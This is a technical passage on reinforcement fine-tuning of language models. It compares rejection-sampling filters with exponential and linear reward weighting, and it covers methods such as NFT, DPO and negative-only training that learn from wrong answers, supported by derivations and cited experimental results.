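The exponential is the solution to a trade-off. Suppose a developer wants a policy $\pi$ with a high expected reward that also stays close to the old policy, and charges $\beta$ for each unit of KL divergence between them:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}.$$

Now define a candidate target, the old policy times the exponential weight, rescaled to sum to 1:

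$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{old}}) + \beta\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the old policy and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so the candidate $\pi^*$ is the best policy for this trade-off. Peng and colleagues get the same form by limiting the divergence instead of penalizing it, which makes $\beta$ the multiplier that enforces the limit. In practice they keep $\beta$ fixed.

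A network cannot be set to $\pi^*$ directly, so training minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$. This is equivalent to maximising $\sum_y \pi^*(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$. Averaging $\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over samples from the old policy, each weighted by $e^{r/\beta}$, estimates this sum up to the factor $1/Z$.

For a single prompt, $1/Z$ changes only the step size. Across prompts, omitting it, as the plain loss does, gives more weight to those with a large $Z$. With a binary reward and $\beta = 0.2$, the average weight per sample is 8.4 for a prompt with a pass rate of 0.05 and 74.7 for one with a pass rate of 0.5. The easier prompt therefore counts about nine times as much, which is close to the tenfold imbalance of pooled RFT. The baseline $V$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it leaves that prompt's target unchanged, but it reduces the two averages to 6.5 and 6.1. For a prompt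 with a pass rate of 0.95, it reduces the average to 1.2.

### With a binary reward, β only sets the size of the change

If the reward is 0 or 1, every correct response gets the weight $e^{1/\beta}$ and every wrong one gets 1. The target multiplies the odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$, so the new pass rate is

$$\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

The table applies this to the pens example, in which response A starts at 0.20 and response B at 0.05.

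| β | Weight of a correct response | Target for A | Target for B | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.98 |
| Approaching 0 | Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

A stays four times as probable as B in every row. Soft weighting gives correct answers with the same reward the same weight, so it ranks them no differently than the filter does. The last row is the success-conditioned distribution, so the hard filter is the limit of exponential weighting as $\beta$ goes to 0. An online note, *Rejection Sampling as Reinforcement Learning*, places the filter at the limit as $\beta$ goes to infinity, but the weights become equal in that limit. The note also proves that the target probability of a correct response is at most its old probability divided by $p$, a bound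 that the hard filter reaches exactly.

With a binary reward, the soft target is also a mixture of the old policy and the success-conditioned distribution. The old policy's share is $1/Z$, which is 70 percent in the pens example at $\beta = 1$. Training on this target means imitating wrong answers, at a lower weight than correct ones, to stay near the old policy. Developers who use RFT can get a similar restraint with less compute by stopping after a few passes over the accepted responses. Neither method has the negative weights needed to lower the probability of particular wrong answers.

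### What a cutoff discards

Graded rewards are different. Suppose four equally probable responses to a prompt score 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The table shows each one's share of the training weight.

| Score | Cutoff at 0.5 | Exponential, β = 0.3 | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Average score of the target | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

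Filtering loses the ranking among the responses it keeps, so a response scored 0.9 counts the same as one scored 0.7. It also loses partial successes. A program that passes nine of ten tests may contain most of a correct solution, but a filter that requires all ten discards it, just as it would an empty file. Near the cutoff, small differences in score matter too much. With a cutoff of 0.5, the filter rejects a response that a judge scores 0.49 and gives full weight to one scored 0.51, although the judge could hardly tell the two apart.

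The filter's target still has the highest average score in the table, because the two soft weightings give some weight to poor responses. Exponential weights overtake it at a lower temperature, reaching 0.81 at $\beta = 0.2$. But the filter cannot keep improving the model once every response clears the cutoff, because the training data no longer favours better responses over adequate ones. Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues (2026) make this objection to a single cutoff in *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, and add that a policy trained on one can do well at that level and remain poor at higher ones. A very high cutoff brings back the problem of prompts with no accepted response.

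One remedy is to raise the cutoff in stages. ReST, the predecessor of ReST-EM, samples once and then trains in several steps, each with a higher cutoff than the last. In the example, with a cutoff of 0.5 and then 0.8, the model would train first on two responses and then on only the best one.

Another remedy is to draw a random cutoff for each response, uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep the response if its score is higher. The probability of keeping a response then equals its score, so a response that scores 0.9 is kept 90 percent of the time. Every kept response still has a weight of 1, but the expected weights are the linear ones in the last column. Russo describes an equivalent procedure that labels each response a success with probability equal to its score, so all his results for binary rewards also apply to graded ones.

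The effect of linear weights builds up over rounds, though it looks weak in the table. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) shows that after $k$ exact rounds on a single choice, the probability of each option is proportional to its original probability times its expected reward to the power $k$. In the example, the response with a score of 0.9 has 43 percent of the probability after one round, 77 percent after five and 92 percent after ten. With a fixed cutoff at 0.5, it stays at 50 percent however many rounds follow. Brun and Sun also prove that repeated linear weighting converges to the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy can take, including in tasks with many steps. Other actions are excluded because a probability that starts at zero stays at zero.

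### Why filtering on a binary reward cannot lower the pass rate

Expectation-maximisation already gave one guarantee for RFT. A more direct proof also covers cases where success depends partly on luck. The version here follows an online note, ml-notes' *The Applicability Limits of Rejection Sampling Fine-Tuning*, whose author set out to show that RFT can fail in random environments but found that it cannot fail when rewards are binary.

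Suppose the policy picks option $i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and the option then succeeds with probability $q_i$. The pass rate is $V = \sum_i \pi_i q_i$. Among the successes, option $i$ appears in proportion to $\pi_i q_i$, so a model that fits them exactly picks it with probability $\pi_i q_i / V$. Its pass rate is

$$V_+ = \sum_i \frac{\pi_i q_i}{V}\,q_i = \frac{1}{V}\sum_i \pi_i q_i^2.$$

The variance of the success chance across options is $\mathrm{Var}(q) = \sum_i \pi_i q_i^2 - V^2$. Substituting gives

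$$V_+ = V + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{V}.$$

A variance is never negative, so the pass rate cannot fall. It stays the same only if every option the policy uses succeeds equally often.

In the pens example, if training changes only how often the model chooses each opening step, the pass rate rises from 0.25 to 0.34. The model initially opens with division half the time and multiplication the other half, and it succeeds with probability 0.4 after division and 0.1 after multiplication. The variance of these success probabilities is 0.0225, and dividing it by the initial pass rate of 0.25 gives the gain of 0.09.

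The same argument applies at each step of a multi-step task. Picking better next steps helps even if the rest of the policy stays the same, and the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning, shows that making all these changes together also helps. Brun and Sun extend the result to graded rewards with linear weights. All these results assume unlimited samples and a model that fits its target exactly.

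The guaranteed improvement can be small. Russo gives an example with two options that succeed with probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that picks each option half the time has a success rate of 0.5. One round of filtering raises that rate to 0.50005, and this increase is 1 percent of the possible gain. Brun and Sun's formula implies that the policy would need about 230 exact rounds to pick the better option 99 percent of the time.

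Russo also shows that the relative gain from improving a single choice equals the chi-squared divergence between the old and new policies, which is the average squared relative change in each option's probability. In the opening step of the pens example, one probability rises by 60 percent and the other falls by 60 percent, so the divergence is 0.36, and the gain of 0.09 is 36 percent of the starting value of 0.25. Developers could use the divergence to check how much a filter has improved the model, with a small divergence indicating a small improvement. This requires no new samples, since they can compare the two models' probabilities on existing successful responses. Russo leaves open how well the diagnostic works in realistic training.

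The two kinds of weight also correspond to different measures of distance from the old policy. Exponential weights maximise the expected gain under a limit on KL divergence. Russo proves that filtering maximises it under a limit on chi-squared divergence, where the data automatically determine the limit. A chi-squared limit restricts increases in the probability of rare options much more than a KL limit of the same size. If an option starts with a probability of 0.0001, it can reach at most on the order of 0.01 under a chi-squared limit and 0.1 under a KL limit.

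### When a cutoff rewards luck

The guarantee fails once a cutoff turns a graded reward into a binary one. Two counterexamples in ml-notes show this. Both are bandit problems, where the policy makes a single choice between two options whose payoffs may be random. The policy starts by picking each option half the time.

In the first, which I will call the coin-flip game, a safe option always gives a reward of 0.1. A risky option gives 1 or −1 with equal probability, so its average reward is 0. With any cutoff between 0.1 and 1, all accepted samples come from the risky option, so the trained policy always picks it and the policy's average reward falls from 0.05 to 0.

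In the second, the jackpot game, the safe option always pays 1, and the risky one pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. The starting policy picks each option half the time, for an average payoff of 5.5. A cutoff just above 0 accepts the safe option every time and the risky one a tenth of the time, so the trained policy picks the safe option ten times as often as the risky one. Its average payoff falls to 1.8, because the filter counts a payoff of 100 the same as a payoff of 1.

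Exponential weights do not reliably solve the problem. In the coin-flip game with $\beta = 1$, the safe option gets a weight of $e^{0.1} = 1.11$. The risky option gets 2.72 when it wins and 0.37 when it loses, which averages 1.54, so the policy moves towards it. The exponential rises faster for a win than it falls for a loss, so an option with variable payoffs gets extra weight. The policy improves only when $\beta$ is above about 5, and then only slightly.

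Linear weights improve the policy in both games. Weights cannot be negative, so we first add 1 to every payoff in the coin-flip game. The safe option then has a weight of 1.1, and the risky option has an average weight of 1. The table shows the expected payoff after one exact round.

| Weighting | Coin-flip game | Jackpot game |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.050 | 5.5 |
| Cutoff | 0 | 1.8 |
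| Exponential, β = 1 | 0.042 | 10.0 |
| Linear, with 1 added in the coin-flip game | 0.052 | 9.2 |

An option's average linear weight equals its expected reward, so luck averages out and the variance proof holds with expected rewards in place of success chances. However, linear weights depend on where zero lies. Adding 10 instead of 1 to the payoffs in the coin-flip game still improves the policy, but only to 0.0502. Exponential weights, by contrast, stay the same when a constant is added to every score but change when the scores are rescaled.

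The exponential result in the jackpot game also depends on a weight of $e^{100}$, which no training run could use. Peng and colleagues cap the weights because large ones can make the gradients explode. With a cap of 20, the value in the jackpot game would rise only from 5.5 to 5.6.

These failures occur only when a response's score depends partly on luck. If each response always receives the same score, then in the ideal case no weighting that never decreases as the score rises, including any cutoff, can lower the expected score. Suppose we draw two responses independently, with scores $r$ and $r'$ and weights $w$ and $w'$. The response with the higher score never has the lower weight, so $(w-w')(r-r')$ is never negative. Averaging over all pairs gives $\mathbb{E}[wr] \ge \mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[r]$, and dividing by $\mathbb{E}[w]$ shows that the weighted average score is at least the original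 average.

A language model that answers a question and is scored by a fixed program or reward model is in this safe position with respect to that score. An agent that browses a changing website is not, and neither is a model whose judge gives different marks to the same text. Filtering can also lower the policy's value when there is a penalty for taking many steps, because successful runs are then worth different amounts. If success after $t$ steps is worth $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is slightly less than 1, ml-notes shows that keeping every successful run leaves the policy with at least $\gamma^T$ times its original value, where $T$ is the maximum number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and at most 20 steps, at least about 82 percent of the value remains.

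Cutoffs can also beat linear weights when rewards are partly random. Russo shows this with 100 options that are equally likely to be picked at first. One reliably gives a reward of about 0.9. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are mostly near 0 or near 1. Linear weights make the good option less than twice as likely as each of the others. A moderately high cutoff gives it a larger advantage, because its reward nearly always exceeds the cutoff and the others' usually don't. If both shape parameters of the 99 reward distributions are 0.5, the middle of Russo's range, the average reward rises from 0.504 to 0.507 with linear weights and to 0.512 with a cutoff at 0.8. With a cutoff at 0.99 it falls to 0.501, because each of the other options exceeds 0.99 more often than the good one does.

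In Russo's formula, the gain from a cutoff relative to the gain from linear weights is the product of two factors. The first is how much more sharply the cutoff distinguishes the options, and the second is how well its ranking of them correlates with the true ranking. Raising the cutoff usually improves the first factor and worsens the second.

### Binary and exponential weights in simulated control

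The most direct comparison of a filter with exponential weights comes from robotics. *Critic Regularized Regression* (Wang, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) trained simulated bodies and robot arms on fixed recordings of earlier behaviour, much of it poor. A second network, the critic, was trained to predict the average total reward that follows an action, which reduces the role of luck. The advantage of a recorded action is the critic's prediction for it minus the average prediction for actions from the current policy. The filter keeps an action if its advantage is positive, while the exponential version gives it a weight of $\exp(\text{advantage}/\beta)$, with the weight capped at 20.

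They use their own bandit example to show why a critic is needed. One option pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and supplies two thirds of the data, and the other always pays 0.9. Exponential weights on the observed payoffs leave the worse option more probable than the better one at every temperature. Calculating from their numbers gives the better option a probability of at most 42 percent, compared with 47 percent under linear weights. A critic that has learned the average payoffs, 0.5 and 0.9, can identify the better option.

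The table gives scores on half of their 16 control and locomotion tasks, along with plain imitation of all the data.

| Task | Imitation of all data | Filter | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | 386 | 860 | 664 |
| Walker, standing | 386 | 881 | 797 |
| Cheetah, running | 407 | 453 | 577 |
| Rodent, two-tap timing | 325 | 615 | 543 |
| Humanoid, running | 382 | 412 | 586 |
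| Humanoid, corridor | 220 | 484 | 918 |
| Humanoid, gaps | 149 | 149 | 546 |
| Rodent, gaps | 463 | 492 | 957 |

The filter scored higher on nine of the 16 tasks, though some of those differences were within the spread between runs. Its advantage was clearest on easy tasks. Exponential weights scored higher on fewer tasks but by much larger margins, with the largest on bodies with many joints. The two did about equally well on four further tasks with a robot arm, where the reward depended only on success or failure.

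Wang and colleagues suggest that easy tasks need only a small amount of good data, so it helps to remove poor actions completely, while the exponential version still copies some of them. On hard tasks, the filter may leave too little to learn from. On the running humanoid, the filter kept 10 to 12 percent of the recorded actions. A stricter filter, which required an action to beat the best of several sampled alternatives instead of their average, kept 2 to 5 percent and scored 226.

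This explanation would apply to language models too, but the experiment differs from RFT. Its filter kept or discarded single actions rather than whole responses, and it relied on a critic's estimates. The dataset was also fixed, whereas a developer using RFT can usually sample more responses if the verifier rejects 90 percent of them.

### Graded rewards for language models

Comparisons in language-model research are less direct. *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024) uses graded rewards to train a model to answer problems within its ability and to say "I don't know" otherwise. A filter that accepts only correct answers cannot teach a model to decline, because it drops every refusal. If the filter accepted refusals as well, they would count as much as correct answers, and refusing immediately would be the easiest way to pass.

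Their method, Auto-CEI, gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones −1. The reward for a refusal depends on how many reasoning steps come before it:

$$r = \frac{1 - e^{-c_2(\ell - c_1)}}{1 + e^{-c_2(\ell - c_1)}}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of steps and $c_1$ starts at the initial model's average. Zhao and colleagues choose $c_2$ so that a refusal two standard deviations longer than average gets a reward of 0.9. If the average is 10 steps and the standard deviation is 2, the reward for a refusal is −0.63 after 8 steps, 0 after 10, 0.63 after 12 and 0.9 after 14.

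Auto-CEI combines filtering with weighting. Each round removes confident wrong answers and resamples the remaining responses according to their rewards. Resampling is another way to apply soft weights, because a response with twice the weight appears about twice as often in the training set and so has about twice the influence during ordinary fine-tuning. In the four-score example with exponential weights, a set of 100 draws would contain about 56 copies of the best response and 4 of the worst. The reward function also changes over time, so that the model has to reason for longer before a refusal is rewarded.

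Zhao and colleagues report precision 10 to 24 percent higher than competing methods on logic, mathematics and planning tasks, with refusals on 18 to 36 percent of problems. The comparison covers the whole method, including the changing reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of graded weights.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues observe that a graded reward is equivalent to a set of filters, one at each possible cutoff. Their method, TailRL, maximises the log-probability that a response's reward exceeds a cutoff, averaged over all cutoffs between 0 and 1. It splits one unit of credit equally among the responses that exceed each cutoff, and weights each response by its total credit across cutoffs.

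TailRL divides the credit for each cutoff equally among the responses that clear it. With scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, all four responses clear every cutoff below 0.1, so each receives 0.1/4 = 0.025. Three clear the cutoffs from 0.1 to 0.4 and receive another 0.3/3 = 0.1 each. Two clear those from 0.4 to 0.7 and receive 0.3/2 = 0.15 each, and only the best response receives the 0.2 for cutoffs from 0.7 to 0.9. The weights are therefore 0.475, 0.275, 0.125 and 0.025, or 53, 31, 14 and 3 percent of the total. These shares are close to those of exponential weights at $\beta = 0.3$, but TailRL doesn't require choosing a temperature. Linear weights use the same cutoffs but give each response full credit for every cutoff it clears, regardless of how many others clear it. At each cutoff, linear weighting thus pools the accepted responses, while TailRL averages them within a prompt. With a binary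 reward, TailRL reduces to MaxRL.

Ramasubramanian and colleagues tested TailRL on four kinds of task, including finding the right element on a computer screen and making programs run faster. On the screen task, TailRL needed 128 to 256 times fewer attempts to match the success rate that RLOO reached with 1,024. On the program task, the fastest of 1,024 programs from TailRL gave an average speedup of 7.7-fold, while GRPO and RLOO had learned to copy the original program. A correctness filter can be a poor fit for this task because it accepts an unchanged program, which passes all its tests, on equal terms with one that runs seven times as fast.

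These experiments compare TailRL with methods that maximise the average reward, and every method samples from the current policy. They support giving rare high scores more weight, but they do not measure what RFT would lose by using a cutoff. TailRL also assumes that the score has no randomness. When the coin-flip game's payoffs are rescaled to between 0 and 1, TailRL's objective is highest for a policy that picks the risky option 90 percent of the time. That may suit a developer who can draw many samples and keep the best, but it is a poor result if the high scores come from a judge's random errors.

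### When filtering is the better choice

Filtering is most clearly better than weighting when scores are noisy but the noise is small compared with their distance from the cutoff. Suppose an inconsistent judge gives two equally good responses scores of 0.9 and 0.7. Exponential weights give the first about twice as much influence at $\beta = 0.3$ and about seven times as much at $\beta = 0.1$, while a filter with a cutoff of 0.5 weights them equally. The filter is worse for responses near the cutoff, where a small error can decide whether a response gets full weight or none.

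Noise also biases exponential weights if it is larger for some responses than for others. Normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of $s$ multiplies the average weight by $e^{s^2/(2\beta^2)}$. If $s$ and $\beta$ are both 0.3, a response with a noisy score gets 65 percent more weight than an equally good one with a reliable score. Linear weights avoid this bias if the errors average to zero.

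A low temperature also reduces the effective amount of training data. If scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, then $n$ responses with exponential weights are equivalent to about $n\,e^{-s^2/\beta^2}$ equally weighted ones. A thousand responses are equivalent to about 370 when $\beta$ equals $s$, and to about 18 when $\beta$ is half of $s$. A filter that keeps the top half leaves 500 equally weighted responses. It also halves the computation needed for fine-tuning, because the model never processes the rejected responses. Soft weighting uses as much computation on a response with 4 percent of the weight as on one with 56 percent.

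## What can be learned from the discarded wrong answers?

RFT gives every wrong answer a weight of zero, although the model has already used computation to write it. If each update uses fresh samples, dropping the failures changes only the noise in the updates, not their average direction. Dropping them loses more when there are few samples or when many updates reuse the same ones. The failures show which mistakes the model tends to make and, with some extra sampling, the step at which an attempt went wrong. Methods that use this information often outperform RFT, but lowering an answer's probability is harder to control than raising it.

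### With fresh samples, only the noise changes

REINFORCE still works if we subtract a number $b$, called the baseline, from every reward. The baseline may differ between prompts but must not depend on the sampled response. It adds this term to the expected gradient:

$$-b\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y) = -b\sum_y \nabla\pi_\theta(y) = -b\,\nabla\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) = 0.$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. With $b = 0$, wrong answers have no weight, as in the first step of RFT. With $b = p$, the mean reward, a correct answer gets a weight of $1-p$ and a wrong one gets $-p$. With $b = 1$, correct answers have no weight and wrong ones get $-1$. Training only on the model's wrong answers with this weight therefore gives, on average, the same gradient as training only on its correct ones.

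The noise does depend on $b$. As an illustration, suppose a prompt has one possible correct answer and one possible wrong answer, and a single score $s$ sets the pass rate through $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. One sample then gives a gradient estimate of $(1-b)(1-p)$ after a success and $bp$ after a failure. The average is $p(1-p)$ for every $b$, and the variance is

$$p(1-p)(1-p-b)^2.$$

| Baseline | Variance at $p = 0.1$ | Variance at $p = 0.5$ | Variance at $p = 0.9$ |
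|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (successes only) | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.0009 |
| Mean reward | 0.058 | 0 | 0.058 |
| 1 (failures only) | 0.0009 | 0.063 | 0.073 |

Subtracting the mean reduces the variance at a pass rate of 0.1 but makes it 64 times as large at 0.9. Without a baseline, a success at $p = 0.9$ changes the score by 0.1 and a failure doesn't change it. Subtracting the mean reduces the change to 0.01 for a success but increases it to 0.81 for the rare failure. In this model, subtracting the mean reduces the variance only if the pass rate is below 2/3.

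Failures-only training has low variance at $p = 0.1$ only because there is one possible wrong answer, so ruling it out leaves the correct one. A language model can give many different wrong answers, and ruling out one of them helps much less.

Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, derive a general formula for the variance without a baseline, which gives the first row of the table in this two-answer case. They describe the variance as extremely high when correct answers are rare, which is true only relative to the average gradient. As the pass rate $p$ approaches zero, the variance itself shrinks towards zero, but the variance divided by the squared average is $(1-p)/p$, which rises from 9 at a pass rate of 0.1 to 99 at 0.01.

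### What a single success or failure changes

Training uses a handful of samples per prompt, so each one's effect matters. A language model turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and rescales the results to sum to 1. As in the earlier three-score model, raising the log-probability of an option $y$ raises its score by $1-\pi(y)$ and lowers the score of every other option $v$ by $\pi(v)$. Lowering the log-probability of $y$ reverses these changes, so every other option's score rises in proportion to its current probability.

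In the pens example, the wrong responses fall into two groups: those that multiply first and fail, mostly by stopping at 24 (probability 0.45), and those that divide first and then make a mistake (0.30). The table shows the result of one gradient step of size 1 if each group is treated as a single response with its own score.

| Response | Before | After raising A | After lowering "multiplies, fails" | After lowering "divides, fails" |
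|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| B (correct) | 0.050 | 0.047 | 0.055 | 0.046 |
| Multiplies, fails | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Divides, fails | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| Pass rate | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Raising the probability of A improves the pass rate most, but it slightly lowers the probability of B, the other correct response. Lowering the probability of the more common failure makes both correct responses more likely, but most of the freed probability goes to the other failure. Lowering the probability of the less common failure mainly makes the common one more likely. Training against a failure doesn't specify a correct response to replace it, as training on a success does, so where the freed probability goes depends on the model's existing probabilities. Negative training therefore works best when the model already gives good alternatives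 a fair amount of probability.

### Why repeated negative steps can destabilise training

Raising a log-probability is self-limiting because the loss $-\log\pi(y)$ cannot fall below zero. Its gradient with respect to the score has size $1-\pi(y)$, which shrinks as the probability approaches 1.

Lowering a wrong answer's probability has no such limit, because the logarithm of a probability can fall forever. Cutting the probability from 0.45 to 0.045 lowers its logarithm by 2.3. Cutting it from 0.000045 to 0.0000045 lowers the logarithm by the same amount, but makes almost no difference to the pass rate. The push on the answer's score even grows slightly, towards 1, as the probability approaches zero. A wrong answer usually shares most of its words with correct ones, and the same model parameters produce both, so continued pushing can damage the correct answers too.

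Fresh sampling limits how hard training pushes down a wrong answer. An answer with probability $\pi$ appears in a fraction $\pi$ of the model's samples, so the average push on its score is $\pi(1-\pi)$, which fades as the answer becomes rare. If training reuses old samples, the answer stays in the data however rare it has become, so the push no longer fades in this way. Importance ratios restore the limit because they shrink along with the answer's probability. Clipping stops the push entirely once a wrong token's probability has fallen by a set fraction. Ordinary RFT needs neither importance ratios nor clipping, because it never directly lowers a response's probability.

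### Training on wrong answers alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH training problems, drawing eight responses per problem. One run updated the model only on correct responses and another only on wrong ones, both with fresh batches and clipping. They compared these runs with GRPO and with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a second network to estimate expected reward.

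| Training | MATH pass@1 (%) | MATH pass@256 (%) | AIME 2025 pass@1 (%) | AIME 2025 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct responses only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong responses only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

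Training on wrong responses alone raised MATH pass@1 by 12.5 points without lowering pass@256. Training on correct responses alone gave a similar pass@1, but the resulting model scored below the untrained model with four or more samples. On AIME 2025, the ten-point difference between these two runs at pass@256 amounts to three problems.

The baseline identity makes the pass@1 result less surprising than the paper's title suggests. On fresh samples, the two halves have the same expected gradient, apart from the effect of averaging over tokens in responses of different lengths. The runs could still differ because each batch was finite and was used for several updates. Zhu and colleagues explain the difference at large $k$ by the softmax gradient, in which raising the probability of one correct response lowers the probability of the alternatives, including other correct ones.

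They repeated the comparison on Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode switched off, so that it did not reason at length before answering. Training on wrong responses raised its MATH pass@1 to 94.0 percent, close to the 94.5 percent it reaches with thinking switched on. Training on correct responses brought no improvement. The model could already solve these problems with thinking on, so the experiment is about drawing out an ability it already had.

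Both models are Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics before any such training. A weaker model might have fewer good alternatives to receive the probability taken from wrong responses. Performance also declined noticeably when training on wrong responses alone continued for hundreds of gradient steps. It did not decline this way when training also included correct responses at a tenth of the weight.

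### Negative-aware fine-tuning

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, found a way to learn from wrong answers with a supervised loss. NFT stands for negative-aware fine-tuning. It starts from the fact that the old policy is a mixture of its successes and its failures:

$$\pi_{\text{old}} = p\,\pi_+ + (1-p)\,\pi_-.$$

Here $\pi_+$ is the success-conditioned distribution and $\pi_-$ is the same thing for failures. Solving for $\pi_-$ gives $(\pi_{\text{old}} - p\,\pi_+)/(1-p)$. The method puts the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_+$, which turns it into an implicit model of the failures as well. It then fits that implicit model to the wrong answers by maximum likelihood. With $u = \pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$, the loss is

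$$-\log u \ \text{ for a correct answer}, \qquad -\log\frac{1-pu}{1-p} \ \text{ for a wrong one.}$$

With a pass rate of 0.25, the loss on a wrong answer starts at 0 and cannot fall below ln 0.75 = −0.29, even if the answer's probability drops to zero. This removes the incentive to keep lowering the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely. The loss grows without limit as $u$ approaches 4, so training pushes harder against a wrong answer as it becomes more likely. Chen and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, fitting only the wrong answers would recover $\pi_+$, the same target that RFT fits using the correct ones.

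Before the policy moves, $u = 1$, and the loss gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong ones $-p/(1-p)$. Multiplying every weight for the prompt by $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ gives exactly the advantages in GRPO. Multiplying by $1-p$ instead gives REINFORCE with the mean reward subtracted. NFT is therefore a policy gradient on fresh samples, although it is derived differently. It differs from GRPO once the policy moves, because GRPO sets a token's gradient to zero at the clipping limit, while NFT changes the token's weight gradually.

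The practical version applies the loss to each token, skips prompts whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and caps the penalty on wrong tokens that become more likely. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy fell when this penalty grew too large. By default, they cap it at its initial size.

They trained two Qwen2.5 models for about 5,000 gradient steps on about 17,000 mathematics problems with integer answers, sampling new answers throughout. The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks. Iterative DPO trains on pairs of correct and wrong answers, and DAPO is a refinement of GRPO.

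| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Qwen2.5-32B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 29.6 |
| RFT | 48.3 | 52.8 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | Not tested |
| GRPO | 49.5 | Not tested |
| DAPO | 51.2 | 59.9 |
| NFT | 51.7 | 59.2 |

This comparison directly tests the effect of discarding failures, because the methods shared the same training problems, software and general settings. RFT achieved 83 percent of NFT's improvement with the smaller model, a gap of 3.4 points, and 78 percent with the larger, 32B model, a gap of 6.4 points. With the 32B model, the gap was widest on hard competition problems. NFT scored 31.5 percent on AIME 2025 and RFT scored 19.1, while on the easier MATH500 they scored 88.4 and 86.2. Chen and colleagues suggest that failures matter more for larger models, but this comparison cannot establish that because the two models also differ in their mathematical pretraining.

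### Pairing correct answers with wrong ones

Preference optimisation uses failures by contrast. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$ to the same prompt and minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)}\right).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ controls how far the new model moves from it. With a verifier, any correct sample can be the preferred response and any wrong one the rejected response. Developers can repeat the process with samples from the new model, as in RFT.

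The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it can fall while the correct answer becomes less likely. In the pens example, suppose training halves the probability of response A from 0.20 to 0.10 and cuts that of the wrong response that multiplies first from 0.45 to 0.01. The difference rises from 0 to 3.1, so the loss falls even though A has become less likely. The logistic function shrinks the gradient as the difference grows, which slows the drop in the rejected response's probability but sets no lower limit on it.

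In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, iterative DPO finished only 0.6 points ahead of RFT and 2.8 behind NFT. In an earlier study, *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024), Setlur, Garg and colleagues fine-tuned DeepSeek-Math-7B and Llama 2 7B on synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K and MATH, with solutions from GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When they used DPO on ordinary pairs of correct solutions and the model's wrong ones, it did not improve on fine-tuning with the correct solutions alone, even after they tuned $\beta$. They attributed this to the pairs giving every step of a response the same credit.

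### Is a wrong final answer too coarse a label?

A failed solution may contain nine sound steps and one mistake. Penalising the whole response lowers the probability of all ten steps, which seems to teach the model to avoid good reasoning.

With enough fresh samples, the errors in this labelling average out. In the pens example, opening with division is the better choice, yet it leads to failure more often (probability 0.30) than to success (0.20). Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 gives each success a weight of 0.75 and each failure a weight of −0.25. The total for division is then 0.150 − 0.075 = 0.075, and the total for multiplication is 0.0375 − 0.1125 = −0.075. Training therefore favours division, as RFT does.

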